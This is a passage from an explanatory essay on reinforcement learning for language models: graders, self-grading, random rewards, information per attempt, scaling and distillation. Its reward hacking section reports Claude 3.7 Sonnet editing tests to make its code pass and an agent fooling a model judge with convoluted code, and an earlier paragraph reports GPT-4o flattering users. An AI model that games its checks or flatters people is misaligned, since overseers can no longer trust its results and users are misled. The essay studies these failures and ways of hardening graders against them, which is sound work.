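Filtering is closer to what happens in RL. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without a filter, the images degraded badly. When a second network kept only the most realistic 10%, the generator scored 21.2 (lower is better). A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.6.

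The filtering network had been trained on those 60,000 images, so its accept-or-reject decisions still passed information from the real data to the generator. Filters trained on fewer images helped less, and the weaker ones eventually made the generator stall or get worse. Yi and colleagues also proved, for a simple linear model, that repeated filtering moves the generator towards the grader's estimate of the truth. If that estimate is slightly wrong, early gains level off and may reverse. RL differs somewhat because it also learns from failures, but a model trained against a grader for long enough will probably still learn the grader's mistakes.

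### What people supply to a grader

Sources of reward differ in how much human work each new task requires. The table runs roughly from the least to the most.

| Source of reward | What people supply | Where it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own vote or confidence | Only the questions | Short answers that the model often gets right | It rewards agreement, right or wrong |
| Proof checkers and game rules | One set of rules for every task | Formal mathematics, games, some puzzles | The formal statement may not match what people meant |
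| Measured outcomes | A measurement and a reason to trust it | Chip layout, product use, experiments | The measurement is slow or differs from the goal |
| Reference answers | One answer per question | Mathematics, science, factual search | Bad reasoning can reach the right answer |
| Unit tests | Several tests per task, often written already | Software | Tests miss faults, or the agent tampers with them |
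| Rubrics applied by a model | Many criteria per task | Writing, medicine, office work | The criteria leave things out, or the judge is fooled |

A proof checker is the best of these graders. People put a lot of work into writing its rules, but one checker can grade any number of proofs, and it remains as reliable when the proofs get harder. It can only grade proofs of statements that people can write formally. It also gives full reward to a correct proof of the wrong statement. That is harmless when the aim is practice, as with AlphaProof's mistranslated problems, but not when somebody needs the intended theorem proved.

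When the reward is a measured outcome, nobody has to know the right answer. Google trained AlphaChip, a program that lays out computer chips, to minimise a weighted sum of wire length, congestion and density. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that AlphaChip shortened the wiring in one of Google's AI chips by 6.2%. Engineers still needed extensive experiments to choose the weights. Human reactions are a riskier measurement. Patel and AJ attribute part of the flattery that users noticed in OpenAI's GPT-4o to RL on data about which answers users preferred. People evidently like being agreed with, and the reward could not distinguish answers that agreed with users from answers that helped them.

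A reference answer works wherever a program can compare two answers, but it checks only the final answer and not the reasoning behind it. On a question with four choices, a random guess earns the reward a quarter of the time. Existing text contains many reference answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that reward a model for reasoning its way to the next words of an ordinary document, and others that turn questions and answers found on the web into multiple-choice tests. People wrote that material too, so these methods get more out of human text without replacing it.

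Unit tests check behaviour, so they can accept a solution that nobody anticipated, but they rarely check its quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs. A reward based only on passing the tests does not favour the better solutions.

### Letting the model grade itself

If the model could also supply the reward, RL would need no human answers. The usual method is a majority vote. R-Zero, for example, rewards every attempt that gives the model's most common answer. This can work because the most common answer is often more likely to be correct than a single attempt.

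Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with 32 attempts at each question. At its peak, the model's accuracy on three separate tests was about double its starting level. With two of the three training sets, peak accuracy matched that of RL with the true answers. With the third, a set of 17,398 competition-style problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the level eventually reached by RL with the true answers, and then fell sharply. The reward jumped at the same time. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question.

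*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel. All its attempts gave the same answer, so they all earned full reward.

He and colleagues explain why voting leads this way. Let *p* be the share of attempts that give the majority answer. In an idealised version of the method, one update changes it to

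*p*′ = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*),

where *k* is greater than 1 and depends on how far the method lets the model move. With *k* = 2, a majority of 40% becomes 57%, then 73%, then 84%. The formula contains nothing about whether the answer is right. Training therefore makes the model surer of what it already tended to say, which helps if its first preference was usually correct. In a related experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using its confidence as the reward. On only three did the model's preferred answer change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

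They also tuned the method at length on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Other self-assigned rewards failed differently. Rewarding answers that the model considered probable made them very short, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. Rewarding low uncertainty at each token encouraged repetition. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models which had collapsed under majority voting in mathematics were about as good at programming as before, probably because they could still reason and only their final answers were affected. But models that collapsed under confidence rewards also got worse at other tasks.

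Self-grading is safer when the model trains on few problems. In He and colleagues' tests, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, whereas training on 512 or more led to collapse. A model can therefore practise briefly on the questions it has to answer. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when accuracy peaks on a small set of questions with known answers, which requires some human labels, but very few.

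Asking the model to check each answer separately seems more promising than counting votes. He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. At first the model learned to exploit its own checking, and the reward became less accurate around step 200, but its accuracy then recovered while the share of correct solutions kept rising. For a model that had already learned to follow instructions, that share rose from just over 60% to over 80%. Countdown is an easy case because a short program can check solutions perfectly using only arithmetic, so the experiment does not show how well a model can judge work that no program can check.

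### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that some models improve even when the reward is meaningless. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Attempts that earn the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
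| Those that match the untrained model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| Those that match a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those that put the final answer in a box | 13.8 |

The effect barely extended beyond the Qwen family. Llama and OLMo models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. This cannot explain the whole gain, because if each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, writing code every time would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, about half the gain.

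A random reward can make a model do more of what it usually does because GRPO limits how much each update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, to 1, so the limit never cuts off an increase, but it does cut off large decreases. Tokens that are already likely therefore become more likely on average, whereas without the limit the random increases and decreases should cancel out.

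Other researchers dispute this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the limit mainly makes a model's output less varied and carries no useful information. The model may also have seen the test before. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the prompt format lowered the untrained model's score, so part of the gain may only have reversed that drop. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) concludes that random rewards help only when the starting model can already produce the useful behaviour.

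Whatever the mechanism, a higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a new kind of reward works, especially with a Qwen model. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, the rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers did clearly better. This caution applies to Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, which all used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a separate study, He et al. found that a Llama base model collapsed within 40 steps when majority voting supplied the reward.

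### Reward hacking

A grader can make many mistakes and still teach the right thing. Suppose it accepts correct attempts with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the attempts are correct, the average reward is

*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*,

which rises with *p* as long as *a* is greater than *b*. Random errors therefore slow learning without changing its direction. Consistent errors are much worse. If one kind of wrong attempt always passes, a model can raise its reward by producing more of that kind, which is reward hacking.

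RL is good at finding such errors because it reinforces anything that scores well. On a task too hard for the model to solve honestly, if one attempt in 64 tricks the grader, that attempt gets the full advantage of +7.9. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests to make its code pass. *Gaia2* (2026) used a model as part of the grader for an office-style agent. During RL, the agent learned to put increasingly complicated code into its messages, which confused that model into approving them. An extra check on message style stopped this.

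*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often agents take such shortcuts when working with tools. The rate was 6.5% in the original environments and 0.8% after the researchers hardened them, mainly by separating the agent from the grading code and restricting its access to files. The agents completed about 83% of tasks in both cases, so these changes did not make the tasks more difficult to solve honestly. Hacking was rare on tasks of one or two steps and rose sharply at five, which is a bad sign for training agents on long tasks.

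Most of the work in hardening a grader is repeated revision, and models can now do some of it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) has one model attack a grader, a second repair it, and a third confirm that an honest solution still passes. The third model is needed because the simplest way to stop cheating is to reject nearly everything. On KernelBench, a set of tasks about speeding up programs for AI chips, this method reduced the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 from 61% to zero, even though a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, made all the repairs. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) also found that weaker models could protect graders against stronger ones on three sets of tasks. This is useful because developers have to build graders before they have the model that will train on them.

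He and colleagues argue that external graders stay equally reliable however good the model becomes. This is true of a proof checker, but not of most graders for agents. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a model too weak to produce an exploit cannot learn to use it, so a test suite may look sound until a better model finds the gap. Developers may therefore have to harden their graders again for each new generation of models, which will take computing power or human attention.

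### Work without a clear check

A strategy memo has no correct answer, and no program can test it. The main way to apply RL to such work is a rubric, a list of criteria like those that experts write for office tasks, which a model checks one at a time. In the version that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, each criterion *k* has a weight *w*ₖ, which is negative for a fault, and the judge records *g*ₖ = 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. The reward is

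*R* = (Σ₊ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ + Σ₋ |*w*ₖ|(1 − *g*ₖ)) / Σ |*w*ₖ|,

where Σ₊ covers the merits, Σ₋ covers the faults, and the last sum covers both.

Suppose a rubric for the memo gives 5 points for a clear recommendation, 3 for answering the main objection and −2 for inventing a figure. Totals range from −2 to 8, so adding 2 and dividing by 10 gives a score between 0 and 1. A memo with a clear recommendation, no answer to the objection and no invented figures scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A blank page scores 0.2 because it contains no invented figures. A memo that meets all three conditions scores 1 even if its recommendation is foolish, since no criterion covers the recommendation's quality.

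Developers limit the judge's discretion where they can. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check criteria with a definite answer, such as a particular time or option, and leaves only the rest to a model. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares answers in pairs and guides the judge with general principles instead of a fixed scoring scheme. This could reduce human work considerably, because people would not have to write new criteria for every task. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a system called Writing-Zero also compares answers in pairs for creative writing. This suits the subject because most readers find it easier to say which of two stories they prefer than to score either out of ten.

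Leading developers were already using rubrics in 2025. Patel and AJ report that OpenAI trained its Deep Research agent partly on tasks that a model graded with rubrics, and that Alibaba used model judges in a stage of RL for its Qwen3 models that covered more than 20 subjects. OpenAI also had over 260 physicians write rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. These projects show that the method is practical, but they don't isolate its contribution.

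*Autorubric* (2026) does report a modest gain on a separate test. The model trained on 402 prompts, each with several instructions to follow and an average of 7.4 grading criteria. Its average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. On the separate test, which programs can grade, results were level or better for eight of nine kinds of instruction, with gains of at most 4.5 points. About 3,000 expert-approved criteria therefore produced a small improvement in a skill that is fairly easy to check. The survey finds that rubrics also help when reference answers exist, because they add detail to a right-or-wrong grade. This may be their most dependable use.

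For open-ended work, improvement depends on whether a model judges better than it produces. If it does, training with rubrics can improve its writing until it reaches the judge's standard. Further training will probably push it towards the judge's particular tastes, as Yi and colleagues' result suggests. Someone with better taste then has to write new criteria or correct the judge.

Management is harder to grade than writing, and there seems to be little published work on RL for it. A rubric can grade a plan for reorganising a department, but the plan's value depends on how the staff respond over the following year. Nobody can run the same department 64 times to compare the results. A developer could simulate the staff with models, but the reward would depend on how well those models imitate people, and checking that would require records of real reorganisations and their results.

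## How much each attempt teaches and what it costs

Even a perfect grader provides very little information about each attempt, only whether it passed or failed, and a model may have to write half a million tokens to get that result. Developers who replace human data with attempts must therefore spend computing power and time on them.

### The most a grade can convey

Information theory measures a message by how surprising it is. An outcome with probability *p* conveys −log₂ *p* bits when it happens, so a coin toss conveys 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 chance conveys 10. If a model's pass rate on a task is *p*, a pass conveys −log₂ *p* bits and a fail conveys −log₂(1 − *p*) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average for one attempt:

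*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The average information in a pass/fail result is highest at a pass rate of 50%, where it equals 1 bit per attempt. At a pass rate of 2%, a pass conveys 5.6 bits but happens once in 50 attempts, and a fail conveys about 0.03 bits, so the average is 0.14 bits. A group of 64 attempts at that task therefore conveys at most 9 bits. The limit is the same for an attempt of a thousand tokens as for one of half a million, because the formula does not include length.

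In pretraining, the model sees the right answer instead of a grade. The essay *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, gives the example of a model completing "The sky is". Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of one in 100,000. Pretraining immediately raises that probability. In RL, the model might guess "halcyon", be marked wrong, and need around 100,000 attempts before it says "blue".

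| Probability of the right answer | Bits from a pass-or-fail grade | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

By this measure, a grade conveys more information than the answer when the pass rate is above 50%. But according to the essay, each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes roughly the same amount of compute. A model that started from nothing would therefore spend most of its training at pass rates where grades convey almost no information.

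### Comparison with pretraining

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimated how much less information a model gets from RL than from pretraining. A token of text conveys at most about 16 bits at the start of pretraining, and about 3 bits once the model can predict most of what it reads. Early reasoning models probably wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt and learned at most one bit from it. Ord guessed that an attempt at an agent task that takes a person an hour or two would require a million tokens. RL would then convey between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computing.

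DeepSeek's published figures give a similar result. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain R1-Zero's base model could convey 44 trillion bits. The AI company Thinking Machines calculates in *LoRA Without Regret* that R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts could convey at most 5.3 million bits. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining compute. That is about 17 million bits per GPU-hour for pretraining and 53 for RL, a ratio of roughly 300,000 to one.

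Yet those 5.3 million bits were enough to make R1-Zero very good at competition mathematics. Counting bits is a poor way to predict improvement because both figures are upper bounds, so a model may absorb much less than it receives, and because some bits are far more useful than others. Ord acknowledges that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is rarely useful.

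*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how few bits can be enough to improve a model. RL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, from 76% to 91% by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Fine-tuning on demonstrations raised the score to only 83% with the same 13 numbers, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

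Morris and colleagues suggest that rewards help a model separate useful behaviour from incidental detail. Over many attempts, behaviour that leads to success correlates with reward, and the effects of other details tend to cancel out. A demonstration does not identify which parts matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method.

Some of the 15-point gain may have come from learning the answer format, because the same model scored 88% on GSM8K in another set-up without this training. Across six tests, most of them harder, adjusting 13 parameters still produced about two-thirds of the gain from adjusting all 7.6 billion. Llama models needed larger updates than Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems.

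The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) similarly argues that if the number of bits were decisive, fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts should easily beat RL, since it provides a signal at every token. The post says that this fine-tuning does worse in practice, but gives no measurements. However, it also says that RL can make only small changes to a model, which is why developers first use mid-training to bring the model close to the target behaviour.

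Ord suspects that the main drawback of RL is a loss of breadth. Pretraining on general text taught models about thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, whereas RL mainly improves the skills that developers choose to train. Consistent with this, R1-Zero made large gains in mathematics but scored poorly on following instructions.

### What more computing buys

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord also estimated the returns to RL from benchmark results by comparing two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. One shows how the score on a mathematics test rose with more computing for RL, and the other how it rose when the trained model used more computing on each answer. Using 100 times more computing on answers raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more on RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from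 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more computing for RL. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 shows about the same slope.

Increasing RL at first added little to the total computing used in training because RL started from such a small base. If RL takes 1% as much computing as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, as the company xAI suggested they were for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that RL could perhaps grow by another 10 to 100 times before further gains required much more total computing.

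Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that if a model can solve a task at all, spending more on answers is often better value than more RL. But it calls the evidence on RL thin, because Ord had to read slopes from a few points on one company's charts. It also argues that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of the cost, and that better methods and tasks have probably improved the returns since. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the best method's score rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's.

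The conclusion is very sensitive to that slope, since doubling it would reduce Ord's 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold. Khatri and colleagues used far less computing power than OpenAI, so their result does not show that OpenAI's slope has doubled, but it does make the 10,000-fold figure a weak basis for forecasts. Even if Epoch AI's reply is right, the number of bits each attempt can provide is still limited, and once RL dominates the budget, using ten times as much RL still raises the total cost nearly tenfold.

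Epoch AI also expects the cost of long answers to fall. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. The same savings should make training attempts cheaper to generate.

### ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public experiments on how RL improves with computing, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a fixed collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, of which the researchers held back 1,000 for testing. More computing therefore meant more attempts at the same problems. They described the pass rate *R* on the test problems with the curve

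*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid / *C*)^*B*),

where *C* is the computing spent so far, *R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling that the run approaches. *C*_mid is the amount of computing that produces half the possible gain, and *B* determines how steeply the curve rises. With *B* = 2, about the value for their best method, the model has half its possible gain at *C*_mid, 80% at twice that amount and 94% at four times. Further training then achieves little.

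Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing techniques into a method called ScaleRL, which had a fitted ceiling of 61%. In the longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. Their comparisons show which choices raise the ceiling and which mostly affect how quickly a model approaches it.

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher ceiling; the larger model passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL computing |
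| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger batches of problems | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% in an early version of the method |
| A different rule for limiting each update | Higher ceiling in an early version |
| Generating attempts while training continues | Similar ceiling, much faster |
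| How to scale the advantages | Little effect on the ceiling |
| More attempts per problem, with fewer problems per batch | Almost no effect on either |

The improvements overlapped. Removing any one technique from the finished method barely changed the ceiling and mainly affected speed. More precise arithmetic, which had added nine points earlier, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger one. Technique therefore seems to matter mainly until a method is sound, after which the ceiling depends more on the model and the length of its attempts.

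The formula also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues left the effect of adding problems for later work, but their curves show that repeated training on the same set eventually stops improving the model, even though every attempt is new.

Developers may not be able to tell early in a run whether performance will reach a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both this curve and a simpler one with no ceiling to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the two curves were often almost identical. When the researchers continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computing, a model trained only on mathematics followed the curve without a ceiling more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions held up well on mathematics tests but were less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and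 colleagues' good predictions may therefore depend partly on having tested the model on problems like those it trained on.

### Long tasks

Agent tasks usually take much longer than mathematics problems. A computer that can generate a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens in an hour can generate only one of a million tokens, so the developer gets a hundredth as many grades. Length also drives Mechanize's estimate of the computing cost per task.

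Longer tasks also tend to have lower pass rates. Suppose an agent gets each action right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task. It will complete 37% of 100-action tasks but only 0.7% of 500-action tasks. A grade conveys at most 0.95 bits for the shorter task and 0.06 for the longer one. Since the longer attempt also has five times as many actions, it provides about one-eightieth as much information per action. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so their pass rate should fall less sharply, but the developer still needs many more attempts to get a success on a longer task.

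In a longer attempt, a single grade also has to cover more actions. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so if one disastrous action ruins an attempt of 500, training makes the 499 sensible ones less likely too. Longer attempts therefore add more irrelevant variation that training has to average out.

### Slow environments

A developer can run thousands of copies of a simulator at once, each as fast as the hardware allows. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours this way. But a cell culture grows at its own speed, and a month-long project takes a month to produce a result. Ord quotes Steve Newman as saying that training models to manage such projects is slow because each month yields only one bit of learning.

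Running many experiments at once provides more grades per month, if the developer can pay for the equipment and materials, but it does not shorten the wait between updates. RL works in sequence, because each step needs attempts from a recently updated model. At one step a month, R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps would take 867 years. ScaleRL can use attempts from a model up to eight updates behind the current one. Even if that allowed eight steps a month, the same number of steps would take more than a century.

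Some RL runs are far shorter. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model took 70 steps of RL on mathematics to reach its final level. At one step a month, that would still take almost six years. Practice in slow environments may therefore be feasible for small adjustments to an already capable model, but hardly for a run as long as R1-Zero's. A developer could replace the laboratory with a simulation, but would need real experiments to find out whether the simulation was accurate.

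### Rewards along the way

Rewarding partial success can make a long attempt more informative. If a task has four subtasks of equal value, an attempt has five possible scores, which convey at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In Explorer-Zero, partial credit nearly halved the share of attempts that scored zero in the simulated apps. Adding subtasks raised the agent's score in the simulated science experiments, but it also changed the tasks that the model set itself.

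Finer scores have diminishing value. A score stored as a 32-bit number could convey up to 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Someone also has to define each intermediate reward, and an agent may learn to collect these rewards without finishing the task.

Another approach is to train a network to estimate an attempt's chance of success while it is still under way. Suppose the estimate is 40% before an agent edits a file and 10% afterwards. The training program can penalise that edit by 0.3, without penalising the earlier actions or waiting for the attempt to end. It could also save computing by stopping attempts early when the estimate is very low.

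AlphaZero used such estimates very successfully, but the evidence for language models is discouraging. PPO, which trains a network to make these estimates, had no advantage over GRPO in DeepSeek's comparison. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* says these networks generally do worse than GRPO-style methods, again without giving measurements.

### Teaching token by token

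The largest measured savings come from on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades every token of a weaker model's attempt. The student, which is the weaker model, attempts a task as in RL. For each token the student chose, the training program looks up the probability that the teacher would have given it, and uses the reward

*r* = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token).

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3 with natural logarithms. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero. The teacher uses little compute because it never has to generate an answer, and the student learns from its own mistakes.

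Thinking Machines cites results from Qwen3's developers, who tried RL and on-policy distillation on a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. RL took 17,920 GPU-hours and raised the score to 67.6%. From the same starting point, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours.

That comparison partly reflects having a better model to learn from. Thinking Machines therefore ran a more controlled test. It trained a base model with RL, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached its teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, while RL had taken 70, and it used 50 to 100 times less computing. This is strong evidence that most of the computing in RL goes into finding a good approach rather than learning it.

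Distillation can also reduce the number of tasks needed. In another test, Thinking Machines trained the student on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem, and the student came close to the teacher's performance on the AIME. Training on one problem with a pass-or-fail reward would often just teach the model to memorize the answer.

Developers also use this method to combine skills. *Motif 3* (2026) describes training seven specialist models and having each one grade a general model's attempts in its own field. The general model needs only one attempt per task, because the program does not have to compare successes with failures, and the specialists are the only graders. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reduced the computing further by randomly varying how much of each attempt it used for training. With three specialist teachers and a small student,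 each update took 61% of the usual computing, and the student kept useful performance in several fields.

These savings exclude the compute used to produce the teacher. In Thinking Machines' controlled test, the teacher needed 70 steps of RL before the copy could learn from it in 10. Distillation therefore reduces the compute it takes to spread a skill to other models, but not to discover it. A copy of the student can act as the teacher if it sees the reference answer and the student does not, but then the developer must have that answer.

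## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones

Distillation can only transfer a skill that some model already has, and RL may also be limited to skills that the base model already has. A base model might solve a hard problem once in every few hundred attempts, and RL might only make that rare success common. In that case, the pretraining text still limits what an agent can do, and RL only brings the agent closer to that limit. If RL can build abilities that the base model lacks, it can make up for some of the missing data.

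### How pass@k works

Researchers test this by giving the base model and the RL-trained model many attempts at the same problems. The measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For each problem they draw *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* that are correct, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain no success. With one success in four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%, because three of the six possible pairs miss the success. The researchers then average the result over all the problems.

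An invented example with four problems shows how a model can win at *k* = 1 and lose at *k* = 256.

| Problem | Base model, pass@1 | After RL, pass@1 | Base model, pass@256 | After RL, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 2% | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| D | 1% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Average | 13% | 61% | 98% | 75% |

RL has made the model far more accurate on A, B and C, but the model can no longer solve D. That loss hardly affects pass@1, since the base model solved D only once in a hundred attempts, but it lowers pass@256 by 23 points. The trained model is better for a user who wants one good answer. The base model's pass@256 is of little practical use without a way to pick out the right answer, but it shows which successes RL could reinforce.

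### The case that RL only draws out

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across many models. For mathematics, they took Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, and compared them to versions that other groups had trained by RL. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the AIME, and the models had up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained models scored higher at *k* = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. Tests on programming and on questions about images gave similar results.

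They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

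The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by about 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Most of the drop in pass@256 therefore came from continued training on the same 2,000 problems. Yue and colleagues also tried five other RL algorithms, and three of them finished slightly above the base model at pass@256 on the new problems. A drop does not seem inevitable, but none of the algorithms raised pass@256 substantially.

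On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested, so the stronger teacher added abilities that the base model lacked.

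Yue and colleagues attribute this result to the base model guiding its own exploration. Language offers so many possible continuations that an attempt far from the model's typical output is usually nonsense and fails. RL then reinforces the successes, which are close to what the model already did. AlphaZero started from scratch and had far fewer moves to choose from. Yue and colleagues leave open whether the result would change with much longer training, or with training agents that act and receive feedback over many turns. All their experiments used problems that a model answers in a single response.

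The newest evidence on this side comes from a study of which tokens RL changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model and its RL-trained version. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the hybrid used the RL model's token, and everywhere else it sampled from the base model. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. On 120 AIME problems, the hybrid scored 18.4% at pass@1, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the RL model. At pass@256, the hybrid scored 67.5% and the RL model 61.4%. The hybrid therefore kept nearly all of RL's gain in accuracy with less of the loss in variety.

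Some of the gain came from the first word. The RL model usually started with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. Using the base model's most likely token wherever the two models differed raised the score to only 14.7%, so the RL model's particular choices mattered. The gain from changing so few tokens fits the view that the base model already has most of the ability it needs. But a few changed tokens do not necessarily mean a small change in ability, since one good choice can redirect the rest of the answer. The hybrid's answers were almost twice as long as the base model's.

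### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer through bad reasoning. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right one within 1,024 attempts.

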